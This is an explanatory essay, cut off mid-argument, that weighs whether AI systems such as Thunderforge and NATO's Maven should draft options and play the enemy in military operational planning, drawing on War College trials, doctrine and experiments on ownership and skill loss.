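# Should AI Advisers Propose Options and Simulate the Enemy in Military Operational Planning?

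## What operational planning is and where an AI adviser enters it

Operational planning is the design of a military campaign or major operation. It lies between national strategy, where a government decides what it wants from a war, and tactics, where units fight single battles. Staffs have done this work for two centuries with maps, paper and long meetings. In the spring of 2025, both the Pentagon and NATO bought AI systems to take over parts of it. Most such systems are built on language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. An AI adviser is a system that drafts options for a campaign, simulates how the enemy might respond, or does both, for a human commander who decides. Soldiers, suppliers and critics disagree about whether to treat these advisers as partners in planning, use them as tools that a staff consults, or keep them out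 of real plans until someone has shown that they are safe.

### The operational level

*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes the operational level as an interface that, in most Western armed forces, turns strategic objectives into tactical action. A headquarters at this level combines land, sea, air and other forces, usually from several countries, and also has to deal with civilian ministries and aid organisations. Its work is difficult because the parts depend on one another. Reinforcing one line of effort may win a local success but exhaust the force elsewhere. Waiting preserves strength but gives up tempo and initiative. Operational art is the military term for the mix of method, experience and judgement that commanders use to strike these balances.

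A corps, a formation of several divisions with tens of thousands of soldiers, might be ordered to seize a rail junction behind the enemy's front. Two routes lead there. The northern route is short but crosses a river. The southern route is longer and runs over open ground, so it takes more time and fuel. The enemy holds both thinly and has a reserve that can reinforce either route but not both. The corps must choose a route and the enemy must commit its reserve before either knows what the other will do. Each side therefore wants to guess the other's choice and hide its own.

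### From mission to written plan

Staffs work through such a problem in a fixed sequence of steps. NATO's keystone text on the subject is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2019), and NATO published a new edition in June 2026. American joint doctrine follows much the same sequence, with slightly different names for the steps.

Planning begins with mission analysis. The staff reads the order from above and works out what it requires, what it forbids, which forces are available and what the planners have to assume. The corps staff first has to establish why the junction matters. If the purpose is to stop enemy supplies, cutting the line further back might work as well, and the staff should not then be choosing only between north and south. Every later step depends on the answer. Mission analysis is also slow. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, planners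 need unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the load limits of road bridges and stocks of everything from ammunition to spare parts. Much of this information is held in ageing computer systems that cannot exchange data, and officers spend hundreds of hours gathering it before they can analyse it.

Meanwhile the intelligence staff studies the enemy. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide this work into four stages: evaluate the battlespace, analyse it, assess what the enemy is able to do, and derive the courses of action open to him. Staffs usually carry at least two of these courses forward. The most likely is the one that best fits the enemy's habits, aims and position. Here, perhaps, he sends the reserve north because that route is shorter. The most dangerous is the one that would do the most damage. He might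 hold the reserve back until the corps is strung out along the southern road, then strike it in the flank. These may be different courses of action, and a plan that prepares only for the most likely one relies on the intelligence staff having judged the enemy's intentions correctly. Park and colleagues warn that errors at this stage carry over into the manoeuvre plan and put soldiers at risk.

Next the staff develops its own courses of action (COAs). Each COA is an option for carrying out the mission that states who does what, where, when and why. American joint doctrine sets five tests for a COA. It is adequate if it would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance, so a northern attack that ends at the river bank fails this test. It is feasible if the corps has the forces, time, space and supplies to carry it out, which in the north depends mainly on bridging equipment. It is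 acceptable if the likely gain justifies the losses and the risk. It is distinguishable if it differs in substance from the other options, so two northern attacks that differ only in which division leads count as one option. It is complete if it covers every part of the operation from start to finish, for the supply columns as well as the tanks.

Options that pass go into a wargame, in which the staff plays each one against an opponent to find its weaknesses. The people who play the enemy form the red cell. Play runs in a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, if the corps feints in the south and begins to bridge the river in the north, the red cell might ignore the feint, send the reserve north and shell the bridges. The staff might then bomb the reserve on the road or turn the feint into the main attack. After each exchange, an experienced umpire, a table of rules or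 a computer simulation determines the results, such as whether the bridges survived and how many hours the reserve lost. This step is called adjudication.

Staffs run a planning wargame to improve an option and find what they have overlooked. It is a poor way to learn who would win, and they do not use it for that. The list of things they overlooked typically includes shortages, when the commander will have to make decisions, and prepared alternatives in case the enemy does something else. In the corps's game, it would also include the urgent need to know where the reserve is at every hour.

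The staff then scores the surviving options against criteria it fixed beforehand, such as speed, expected losses, simplicity or the strain on supply. The result depends on how those criteria are weighted. With the same facts, the northern route probably comes out ahead if speed counts most, but the southern one does if the commander cares more about avoiding a river crossing under fire. The commander then picks an option, amends it, combines two or sends the staff back to start again. Planners write the full plan only after the commander has settled on an option, adding annexes on intelligence, logistics, communications and other subjects. In practice the steps overlap, and Park and colleagues note that under time pressure staffs run several phases of an operation at once.

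### Five things an AI can do in this process

Planners can use an AI system at almost any point in the sequence. Most of what suppliers offer falls under five functions: retrieving, checking, proposing, simulating the enemy and ranking.

Retrieval means finding and condensing existing information, such as the load limit of a bridge on the northern road or the last three reports on the reserve. Language models suit this task because they can read prose reports that older software handled badly. Checking means testing a plan that somebody else has written, for example whether the fuel lasts on the southern route, whether two annexes contradict each other, or whether one division is supposed to be in two places at once. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) reports a naval example from Bob Stephenson, the director of requirements and resources at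 US Indo-Pacific Command. Before a ship moves to launch a missile, someone must know whether it has the fuel to get there, whether it will need refuelling on return, how it will reload and what state the launcher is in. His command wants AI to work through such chains of questions at scale. Checking does not always require a language model, and Park and colleagues point out that older systems that apply explicit doctrinal rules are easier to inspect.

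Proposing means writing courses of action. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that machines can increasingly compare material and produce alternative courses of action far faster than people can unaided. This speed makes the test of distinguishability more important, because twenty quickly produced options may turn out to be two options with small variations.

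Simulating the enemy means supplying the red cell's moves. The system needs an adversary model to do this, which is any explicit representation of how an enemy will act, from a set of rules ("reinforce the shorter route") to a language model instructed to play the opposing general. Ranking means scoring options and putting them in order. A ranking contains weights whether or not anybody chose them. Even if the commander never said how many casualties a day's delay is worth, the order of the options depends on some value for that trade-off.

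These functions differ in how easily a staff can catch a mistake. An officer can look up a bridge's load limit or, with more time, redo a fuel calculation, because both have right answers. The staff has no such way to check a guess about what the enemy commander will do next week, and a ranking that depends on that guess is no more reliable than the guess.

### Where a tool becomes a partner

An AI adviser used as a tool answers questions that the staff has framed, while one used as a partner also frames problems, proposes options before the staff does and challenges the staff's reasoning. Most of the adviser's functions can be performed in either role. Planners who have drafted a northern option and use a system to find the option's weak points are using it as a tool. If the system proposes three options before the staff has drafted any, it is acting as a partner, even if the staff would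 have found the same options. It goes further if it raises the objection during mission analysis that the junction may not be worth taking.

Retrieval is usually the safest kind of tool use. But an AI that opens its summary with the northern bridges and mentions the southern road only in the last line has already begun to frame the problem, even though nobody asked it to.

Public reassurances from officials and suppliers do not show whether a system is a tool or a partner. In early 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, called AI "not a replacement for human decisions" (quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*, 2025). That is true of both tools and partners, since a human commander decides in either case. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that builds such a system, is more specific, and describes a partner in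 the sense used above. In an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, he says the design moves the operator from "in the loop", managing a single process, to "on the loop", applying strategic judgement to the options the system generates.

### Four settings in which a force might allow it

Permission also depends on where the planning takes place. In education, a bad option wastes some class time. War Room (2026) reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models in the academic year 2026 to speed up adjudication in a tabletop exercise. Exercises and experiments come next, in which real staffs work on fictional wars. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs the alliance's large headquarters exercises, held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. According to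 the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the experiment was meant to find out whether people and AI can work as a team in military wargames and what the centre would need in place before using AI in its training and planning.

Contingency plans are real plans for wars that have not begun. Staffs have months to write them and, in principle, time to check them, but an error can go unnoticed for years until a government needs the plan. In live operations, staffs have only hours or days. AI is already used there, at least in support work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that, during the recent war with Iran, technical experts sat beside operators at US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, and prototyped dozens of apps with them.

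A force can decide separately what an AI adviser does and where it is used. It could, for example, let a system retrieve documents in a live operation but allow simulated enemies only in the classroom. A general permission for "AI in planning" therefore leaves most practical questions unanswered.

### Thunderforge

The best-documented American system is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract to build it. Anduril, a defence company, contributes its Lattice software, which combines data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft contributes language models. The first customers are Indo-Pacific Command, which prepares for conflict with China, and European Command. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational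 planning, wargaming*, DIU's solicitation asked for a system that would digest large volumes of planning information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. That request covers retrieval, proposal, simulation and the groundwork for ranking.

The design uses several AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and use other software to do so. Each agent reviews a plan from the perspective of one military domain, such as sea or air, and flags weaknesses that human planners may have missed. This part of the design is checking, but it is unusually proactive because the agents look for problems nobody has asked about. The article that beSpacific excerpts described the project as experimental and at an early stage in 2025. Connections to the Pentagon's own databases and simulations were planned for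 later.

Thunderforge's first public trial was Pacific Sentry, Indo-Pacific Command's annual exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In the first half, in April 2025, the command used AI tools already available online. It intended to add Thunderforge, with its modelling and simulation, in the second half. Stephenson told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025) that the command was using its language model to assess courses of action, and that he "eventually" wanted help understanding a battle in progress.

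Claims about the system go well beyond that. Tadross told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the American planning process "has not evolved since Napoleon", which is a stretch, given that the Prussian army adopted the staff wargame after Napoleon's defeat. Scale AI's autumn 2026 advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applied the 36% figure to planning as a whole, although the test behind it timed only mission analysis, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Bryce Goodman, who leads the programme for DIU, was more candid in 2025, conceding that a language model may present a convincing plan that, on inspection, sends a warship through Australia.

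By late 2026 Thunderforge had not become standard equipment. DIU had planned to extend it to the other combatant commands if it met expectations, but the autumn advertisement still presents it as a DIU project at the original two. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded its maker, Scale AI, a separate $500 million contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of a deal from the previous September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Yet Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a policy paper from the same year, describes AI-enabled wargaming as a very small part of American wargaming and says that the pilots have produced too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or procurement. Because a supplier has no commercial reason to understate the evidence for its own product, this admission deserves more weight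 than the slogans.

Indo-Pacific Command had spread AI through its headquarters by early 2025 and relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's language model. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Stephenson said in March that the command had been working since September to become "model-neutral", able to swap one model for another, and was now "just going faster".

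### NATO's Maven Smart System

Maven is older and broader. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. According to AFCEA, Google was the first contractor and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir makes the present system, and NATO completed its purchase of the system on 25 March 2025. The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform* lists planning as one of several purposes, along with targeting, situational awareness, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions.

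The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO's military headquarters announced this on 30 June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Some later accounts give an August date, which matches a reprint of the release. The milestone means the software met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. A separate accreditation cleared it for use on NATO's classified network, in real missions as well as exercises. Neither step tested whether using the software leads to better plans.

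Most of what Maven does is retrieval. It links command systems that could not previously exchange data, and users can run different AI models on top of it, including models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. By summer 2026 it had more than 10,000 users. Fiona Bradley of Palantir told SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the core of the software has long been integrating, managing and securing data. The officers who run the NATO programme speak of broader goals, such as restoring deterrence and closing a gap in combat experience with hostile armies. These are hopes about what better-connected data might lead to, and the system's record is still too short to test them.

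Maven has come closest to simulating an adversary in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, an exercise that ended on 13 May. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) quotes the centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, as saying that the system automated "scripting and opposition forces responses" there. Scripting means writing the events that players face in an exercise, from a cyberattack to a blocked port. An automated enemy of this kind has to keep a headquarters busy and teach it something. A commander choosing between the northern and the southern route needs a simulated enemy that behaves like the actual opponent, which is much harder to build and verify.

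## The case for AI as a planning partner

In October 2024, five months before Scale AI won the Thunderforge contract, William Barry and Blair Wilcox argued in War Room that the US Army should want AI to be more than a tool. Barry, a professor of emerging technology at the Army War College, and Wilcox, a lieutenant colonel and strategist there, had been trying out an AI-enabled strategic adviser, which they called "a partner, not a tool", with officers at the college.

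Their article opens at the headquarters of US Army Europe and Africa in the months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Six planners had to decide where to place American forces along NATO's eastern flank. Their general wanted options that would reassure the allies and deter Russia from attacking NATO territory. Four of the six had graduated from the Army's school for advanced planners, and the other two were a strategist and a logistician. They had little time for research or chance to consult outsiders, and sometimes they had only a map and what they already knew. The first recommendations were often the "best guess" of a few talented mid-ranking officers. Barry and Wilcox argue that an AI adviser could have given the planners in seconds the estimates that took them an hour or two. In their view, the planners could also have discussed with it whether troops near the border would provoke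 Russia, and it could have kept offering suggestions without tiring.

### The trials at the War College

Barry first used the adviser in a seminar, after training it on the readings for the first eleven lessons. In the first lesson he kept it hidden behind a laptop screen and passed on what he learned from it. Students called his advantage "unfair", and in the third lesson they insisted on seeing it. For the remaining 27 of its 41 hours with the class, the adviser was on a monitor beside him. In the sixth lesson the instructor asked it for the day's three main points, which it produced in about five seconds. As he copied them onto the whiteboard, he noticed that it had missed two principles and that another needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox consider this a breakthrough because it deepened the discussion, though a student's good but incomplete summary might have done the same.

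The other trial was a course for 23 two-star officers, who had to allocate resources in a fictional humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One of them asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective, with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The adviser calculated about six hours and added several recommendations for making the move easier. The Marine Corps participant then proposed a change to the plan. Barry and Wilcox value the unrequested recommendations rather than the calculation, which was ordinary tool use.

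This is weak evidence. Barry had developed the system over ten years, operated it in the seminar and co-wrote the account. The article reports impressions, such as a helicopter pilot's remark that his scepticism had faded. No comparison group did the same work without the adviser, so nobody can tell whether it improved the officers' planning.

The system also differed from what armed forces are now buying. Barry and Wilcox distinguished it sharply from generative AI, which includes language models. They described a hybrid that combines several techniques, adapts to the group and asks its users questions. In May 2025, in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, they suggested shielding planning teams from purely generative tools for developing courses of action. Success in their seminar would therefore be weak evidence for Thunderforge, which runs on language models.

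The argument can stand without the trials, however, and others have since taken it up. It has five premises:

- Planning staffs are small, tired and short of time.
- They consider too few options.
- Human red cells are scarce and tend to imagine an enemy like themselves.
- A machine that speaks up unasked finds what nobody thought to ask.
- The commander still decides.

All but the last are empirical claims about staffs and machines, so experiments could test them. The last is partly a rule that a force can simply adopt and partly a prediction that people will follow it under pressure.

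### Too little time, too few options

Few soldiers dispute that planners are overworked. An operations officer in an Army division told Barry and Wilcox that, when people or experience are short in a crisis, it is often easier "to edit than create". In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, an international relations scholar and Army reserve officer, complains that headquarters have grown too big, which makes them slow to coordinate and easy to hit with missiles and drones. A headquarters that size can still be short of planners if six people write the options while everyone else updates slides and estimates. Jensen would hand that routine work to AI agents and use the hours saved for "what if" questions. But he also wants smaller staffs, and if an army cuts posts as fast as software saves hours, its remaining planners will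 be as pressed as before.

Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, go further, arguing that small AI-enabled staffs generate better options, faster, than large traditional ones. Their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared how three designs for such a staff would handle a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, missile strikes on it and an invasion. In the best design, officers and AI agents worked in a continuous loop, revising the plan throughout so that the commander always had current options to refine. But all three designs used AI, so comparing them cannot show that any of them beats a staff without it. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

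The complaint that commanders get too few options is easy to overstate. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) describes a hypothetical commander in Arctic Norway who once asked his staff for three plans and now has thousands on his screen, ranked by machine. No commander can read thousands of plans, so he will read the top few, and the ranking will largely determine his choice.

A better version of the premise is that AI can give planners a wider range of options. Jensen proposes varying the assumptions behind a plan, which should produce options that differ in kind. For the corps that must seize a rail junction, planners might assume in one run that the enemy's reserve is short of fuel and in another that the river is in flood. The staff could do this by hand if it had the time, so the case for breadth depends on the case that AI saves time.

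*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) offers some evidence of where planners feel they need help. It describes a year of exercises at the Marine Corps's staff college in which a small number of students had access to a language model. Surveys and the vendor's usage records showed that the students used it most during mission analysis, when planners are still widening the range of ideas. They also used it more outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener on it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. Six people covering every aspect of a continental deployment would often be working outside their specialities too.

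### Who plays the enemy

Trained red teamers are rare. In a September 2024 search of the US Army's personnel system, Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found only 235 positions for them across the whole Army, including the National Guard and the Reserve. The Army had stopped funding its red-teaming school in 2021 and moved the $2.5 million elsewhere. Oren proposes restoring the teaching and putting trained people into units down to the battalion. The shortage is therefore partly the result of a budget decision that would be cheap to reverse by military standards.

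Advocates of AI-played red cells can answer that a school does not solve the other problems. According to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a typical analytical game costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars, the best players are overbooked, and Russians or Chinese with government connections are even harder to recruit. AI role players would make games shorter and cheap enough to repeat. They would also let designers write several paths to war instead of the single worst case from which, according to the article, China always wins. A practitioner writing in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) sees repetition as the main gain. A human game gets one or two runs, while software can play a scenario thousands of times with different openings and enemy moves before the human players start. He rates the AI red cell as "decent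 (not perfect)".

This argument has advanced furthest in training. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, write that officers who know how an exercise works may learn to beat the exercise rather than a thinking opponent. They want AI to vary the enemy's behaviour while instructors keep control of the teaching. The US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth tried something similar in November 2025. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, shows student officers meeting to check the enemy reaction the AI had produced. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits the exercise with faster work and deeper use of doctrine among novice planners. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports a call to make such games the default in the college's planning exercises from the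 2026–27 academic year.

Human red cells are scarce and expensive, but a harder problem is that they mirror their own side. Officers who would send their own reserve north because the road is shorter will expect the enemy to do the same. *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare* (James and Brahimi, 2025), published by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, offers the boldest solution. It proposes that AI should emulate how a particular adversary reasons. The paper distinguishes what a commander has been taught, such as doctrine and procedure, from how history, culture and grievance have shaped him. It suggests that a Chinese commander shaped by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be wary of mountains, and that a language model trained on Chinese memoirs and military histories could pick that up where a model built on force ratios would not. The aim is "strategic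 empathy", an understanding of how the other side sees its own interests and dangers, which might also prevent unintended escalation.

They use "consciousness" in their title as a label for this kind of reasoning, and they ask for regional experts to oversee it. James is a founding partner of a firm that invests in military AI companies. More importantly, the commander wary of mountains is an illustration, and they report no test in which a model predicted such a commander's choices.

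Two recent games offer somewhat more than illustration. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game on 21 July 2026 in which an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing against members of Congress in a crisis over Taiwan. Each side divided a limited stock of tokens among ten targets, from ports to the AI software that schedules cargo. The agent began with the West Coast ports, then moved towards the logistics software that the Americans had left exposed. Jensen and his co-author Emily Harding conclude that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively. But an agent with no knowledge of China might also have attacked whatever was undefended, so the game is better evidence that the agent can play competently than that it can mimic Beijing.

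*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the other game, in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO attachés and senior officers in November 2025. Its moves, which included an invented legal claim and staged video footage, divided the allies over whether to press on or hold back, though experts on Russia found it too rational. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which is studying how language models play wargames, told AFCEA that replicating an adversary is "the much harder question". An AI red cell can be useful even if that question remains open, provided the staff uses it to find gaps in a plan and does not treat its moves as a forecast.

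### What nobody thought to ask

Only the premise about speaking up unasked supports using a partner rather than a tool, because a tool can't help with a question its users have overlooked. A staff comparing the northern and southern routes will ask a tool about bridges and fuel and get useful answers. But the staff will not ask whether cutting the railway further back would work as well, because by then they have stopped thinking about that option.

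Barry and Wilcox's trials offer only limited support for this. Their two best episodes both began with a human question, the general's about the convoy and the instructor's about the lesson. They also describe a third way of working, in which the adviser followed the group's discussion and checked the logic of students' answers before the students presented them. They expect this to be the most powerful use for planning staffs, but give no example of it changing a plan.

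The Marine exercises offer indirect support. In the last and largest of them, most students worked in their own fields, often found the model's answers redundant, and tended to ask one another instead. Chapa and Cantu conclude that planners will come to make little use of a model they are free to ignore. They propose that teams compare their work with its output at fixed points, such as mission analysis and risk assessment. An advocate of partnership can fairly argue that planners will neglect a tool that only answers questions. But the students may have ignored the model because it had little to add in their own specialities, and usage figures cannot show which explanation is right. Wilcox himself has since become more cautious, after watching a class exercise in which neither the students nor the language model raised Taiwan.

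### The commander's decision

Barry and Wilcox, now with Colonel Chase Metcalf, restated the case for partnership in January 2025 in the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*. They borrowed two images from the defence analyst Paul Scharre and others. The centaur, with its human head and horse's body, represents human judgement directing a machine. The minotaur, which has a bull's head, represents people carrying out a machine's decisions, much as warehouse workers fetch the items an algorithm selects. They intend the planning partnership to follow the centaur model. They add that America's adversaries will adopt AI in any case.

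The argument's own example, centaur chess, shows a limit. A person and a program play as a team, but the person adds nothing when a move must come within 30 to 60 seconds. This is in tension with the premise about overwork, since the staff with the least time needs a partner most and is least able to overrule it. Campaign planning is slower than speed chess, however. The six planners of 2022 were too few for the work but had months before the invasion came, which is about as favourable a case as the argument could have. The argument is much weaker for a headquarters that must answer an attack within two hours.

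### Is "partner" the wrong word?

Suppliers have adopted the word "partner". Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a future in which AI is "a genuine mission partner" that makes the first pass at interpreting events and proposing options, while humans set the aim and "own the risk". This is a vendor's ambition, and the objection to calling AI a partner is that humans alone own the risk. A business partner loses money when the firm fails. An officer who recommends the northern crossing may be sending friends over the river and will have to explain the losses, so he checks the bridging tables again. The machine has nothing at stake, and calling it a partner may lead tired people to assume it has taken the care a colleague would. Wilcox himself came to make this point firmly, writing with Metcalf in *AI Command and Staff* (2026) that the person, not the machine, briefs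 the plan and owns the consequences.

The defenders' best answer is that "partner" describes a role in the conversation. A partner can frame the problem, speak first and disagree without having a stake in the outcome. Staffs already give this role to people who will not carry out the plan. Oren recommends using a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whether or not he believes the argument. Red teams took this practice from the Catholic Church. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it may also raise unwelcome objections more readily.

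This answer works for criticism, because the staff can judge an objection on its merits whoever raises it. It works less well for recommendations, because people accept them partly on trust, and an AI adviser doesn't lose its reputation for bad advice as a human consultant would. A sensible partnership therefore lets the AI adviser interrupt but doesn't give its advice the trust a colleague's would get. Any officer who adopts one of its options has to be able to defend it as his own.

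Whether staffs can keep those two things apart is also an empirical question, and the War College trials were poorly suited to answering it. Barry and Wilcox presented their adviser as an avatar with a social manner, which they describe as critical to overcoming people's reluctance to adopt it. A fair test would give two staffs the same system with the same planted errors, introduce it to one as a colleague and to the other as software, and count how many errors each failed to catch.

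## The case for AI as a tool consulted after the staff has thought

In 2024, Blair Wilcox argued that an AI adviser should be a partner. By the winter of 2026, Wilcox's advice to planners was very different. Wilcox and Metcalf still want AI in military planning, but they want officers to work on a problem before showing it to an AI, and to treat its reply as a check on their own blind spots.

### What changed after 2024

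The type of AI system changed first. The adviser in the War Room (2024) article was a hybrid, and a featured example of its work was calculating how long a battalion would take to drive from a port. By 2025 the Army War College was testing Donovan, a language-model product from Scale AI. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long classified wargame that May in which Donovan was bad at this kind of task, guessing movement times instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography and lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. These faults went unfixed because the contract paid for licences but not for repairs.

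The trials had also changed. In 2024 the adviser mostly helped a seminar discuss its reading, but in the 2025 wargames officers had to plan with it and deal with the consequences of their plans.

Wilcox has changed his mind less than it appears, since he never proposed a purely generative system as a partner. In May 2025 he and William Barry warned in their Modern War Institute article of "minotaur drift", in which the machine gradually takes charge. They thought the danger was greatest at the operational level, especially in a corps headquarters during a large war. One could therefore conclude that Wilcox still wants a partner and that the Army bought the wrong machine. Donovan's faults may also soon be out of date, since newer models can pass arithmetic to other software. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology has advanced but say that the cognitive and moral problems remain.

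### Whose plan is it?

US Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command from the science of control. The art is the creative and skilful use of authority through decisions and leadership. The science consists of the systems and procedures that support it, such as reports, staff processes and communications networks. Wilcox and Metcalf assign AI to the science. AI would therefore help estimate how long a division needs to reach a river, while a commander who knows the soldiers would judge whether they are too tired to cross it under fire.

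This division resolves less than it appears to, because a course of action contains both. A feint in the south requires a fuel estimate, but someone must also decide whether deceiving the enemy is worth risking a brigade. Wilcox and Metcalf add that language models cannot reason about unprecedented situations, but their argument about ownership does not depend on that claim.

Supporters of this approach write that a good staff officer treats the problem as his own. This matters especially in an army that practises mission command, in which commanders set the purpose and trust subordinates to use their initiative when the plan no longer fits events. Suppose the corps goes north to the rail junction and the enemy destroys its bridges. Planners who edited a machine's draft may remember only that the southern route came second, while planners who weighed that route themselves will remember why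 they rejected it and what it would take to revive it.

Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and infer that taking people out of planning gives up part of its benefit. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, draw the same lesson from the US Naval War College, where they work. Admiral Nimitz said that the college's games between the world wars, which used model ships on a floor, had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

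Experiments outside the armed forces give the ownership argument some support. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people to reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and measurable, but two weeks later only 46.6% of the people who received them had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8% of those who had written their own. A weaker sense of ownership explained part of the gap. Officers cannot drop an order the way people drop a personal goal, and the divisions that carry out a corps plan don't write it. The finding therefore bears on the planners, who lose some of their sense of ownership when a machine writes the plan for them.

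A closer parallel comes from *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 online participants had fifteen minutes and fifteen documents to prepare for a negotiation with a militia commander who controlled access to a refugee camp. AI help raised their average coverage of the points that experienced negotiators considered important by 3.65 percentage points, but it did not help them foresee more of the risks in their own proposals. It also lowered their sense that the work was their own. This sense of ownership did not differ detectably between participants who received a finished analysis and those who built one up in conversation with the AI, which casts doubt on the idea that officers will feel a plan is theirs if they talk with the AI while it writes.

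Neither experiment asked anyone to repair a plan after it failed, which is when ownership is supposed to help. That part of the argument rests on military experience, and Wilcox and Metcalf describe their wargame evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

### Skills that nobody uses

The second worry, raised by Wilcox and Metcalf, is that officers who routinely hand their thinking to machines will lose the judgement that takes a career to build. There is good evidence of a short-term effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. People who lost access to an AI assistant after using it for 10 to 15 minutes did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had one.

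Evidence from working professionals is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, in which experienced doctors began using AI during colonoscopies. Afterward, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The review's description of this as a "contested first signal" of lost skill seems fair.

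The question is practical for a headquarters because it can lose access to the AI. An enemy may jam the network or bomb the data centre, and a government can withdraw a model overnight, as Indo-Pacific Command learned with Claude.

Staffs can use AI and still keep their skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's later unaided performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. If the same holds for planners, a rule about when to consult AI will protect their skills better than a limit on how often they consult it.

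### Plans built on what can be counted

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian army, gives a different reason for wanting people to frame the problem. He starts from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that troop numbers don't measure courage or will, that the enemy's reactions cannot be predicted with certainty, and that much of a commander's information is wrong.

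Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, relied far more on figures to run the Vietnam War. Territory was a poor measure of progress there, so the Pentagon counted enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and even an accurate total would not have measured the enemy's determination to go on. According to a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to build better equations by including leadership, morale, surprise and luck. Critics replied that nobody could measure these factors well enough to predict a battle.

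Gallitelli thinks COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, repeats the old mistake. A language model drafts a COA, a simulation plays it out, and the system reports friendly losses, enemy losses and a total score. According to Gallitelli, a plan earns 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and loses 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. An attack that destroys five enemy units, loses two of its own and never reaches the rail junction would therefore score 30, while a manoeuvre that bypasses the enemy and takes the junction without a fight would score 10. Gallitelli calls the danger "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulated world but fail in the real one.

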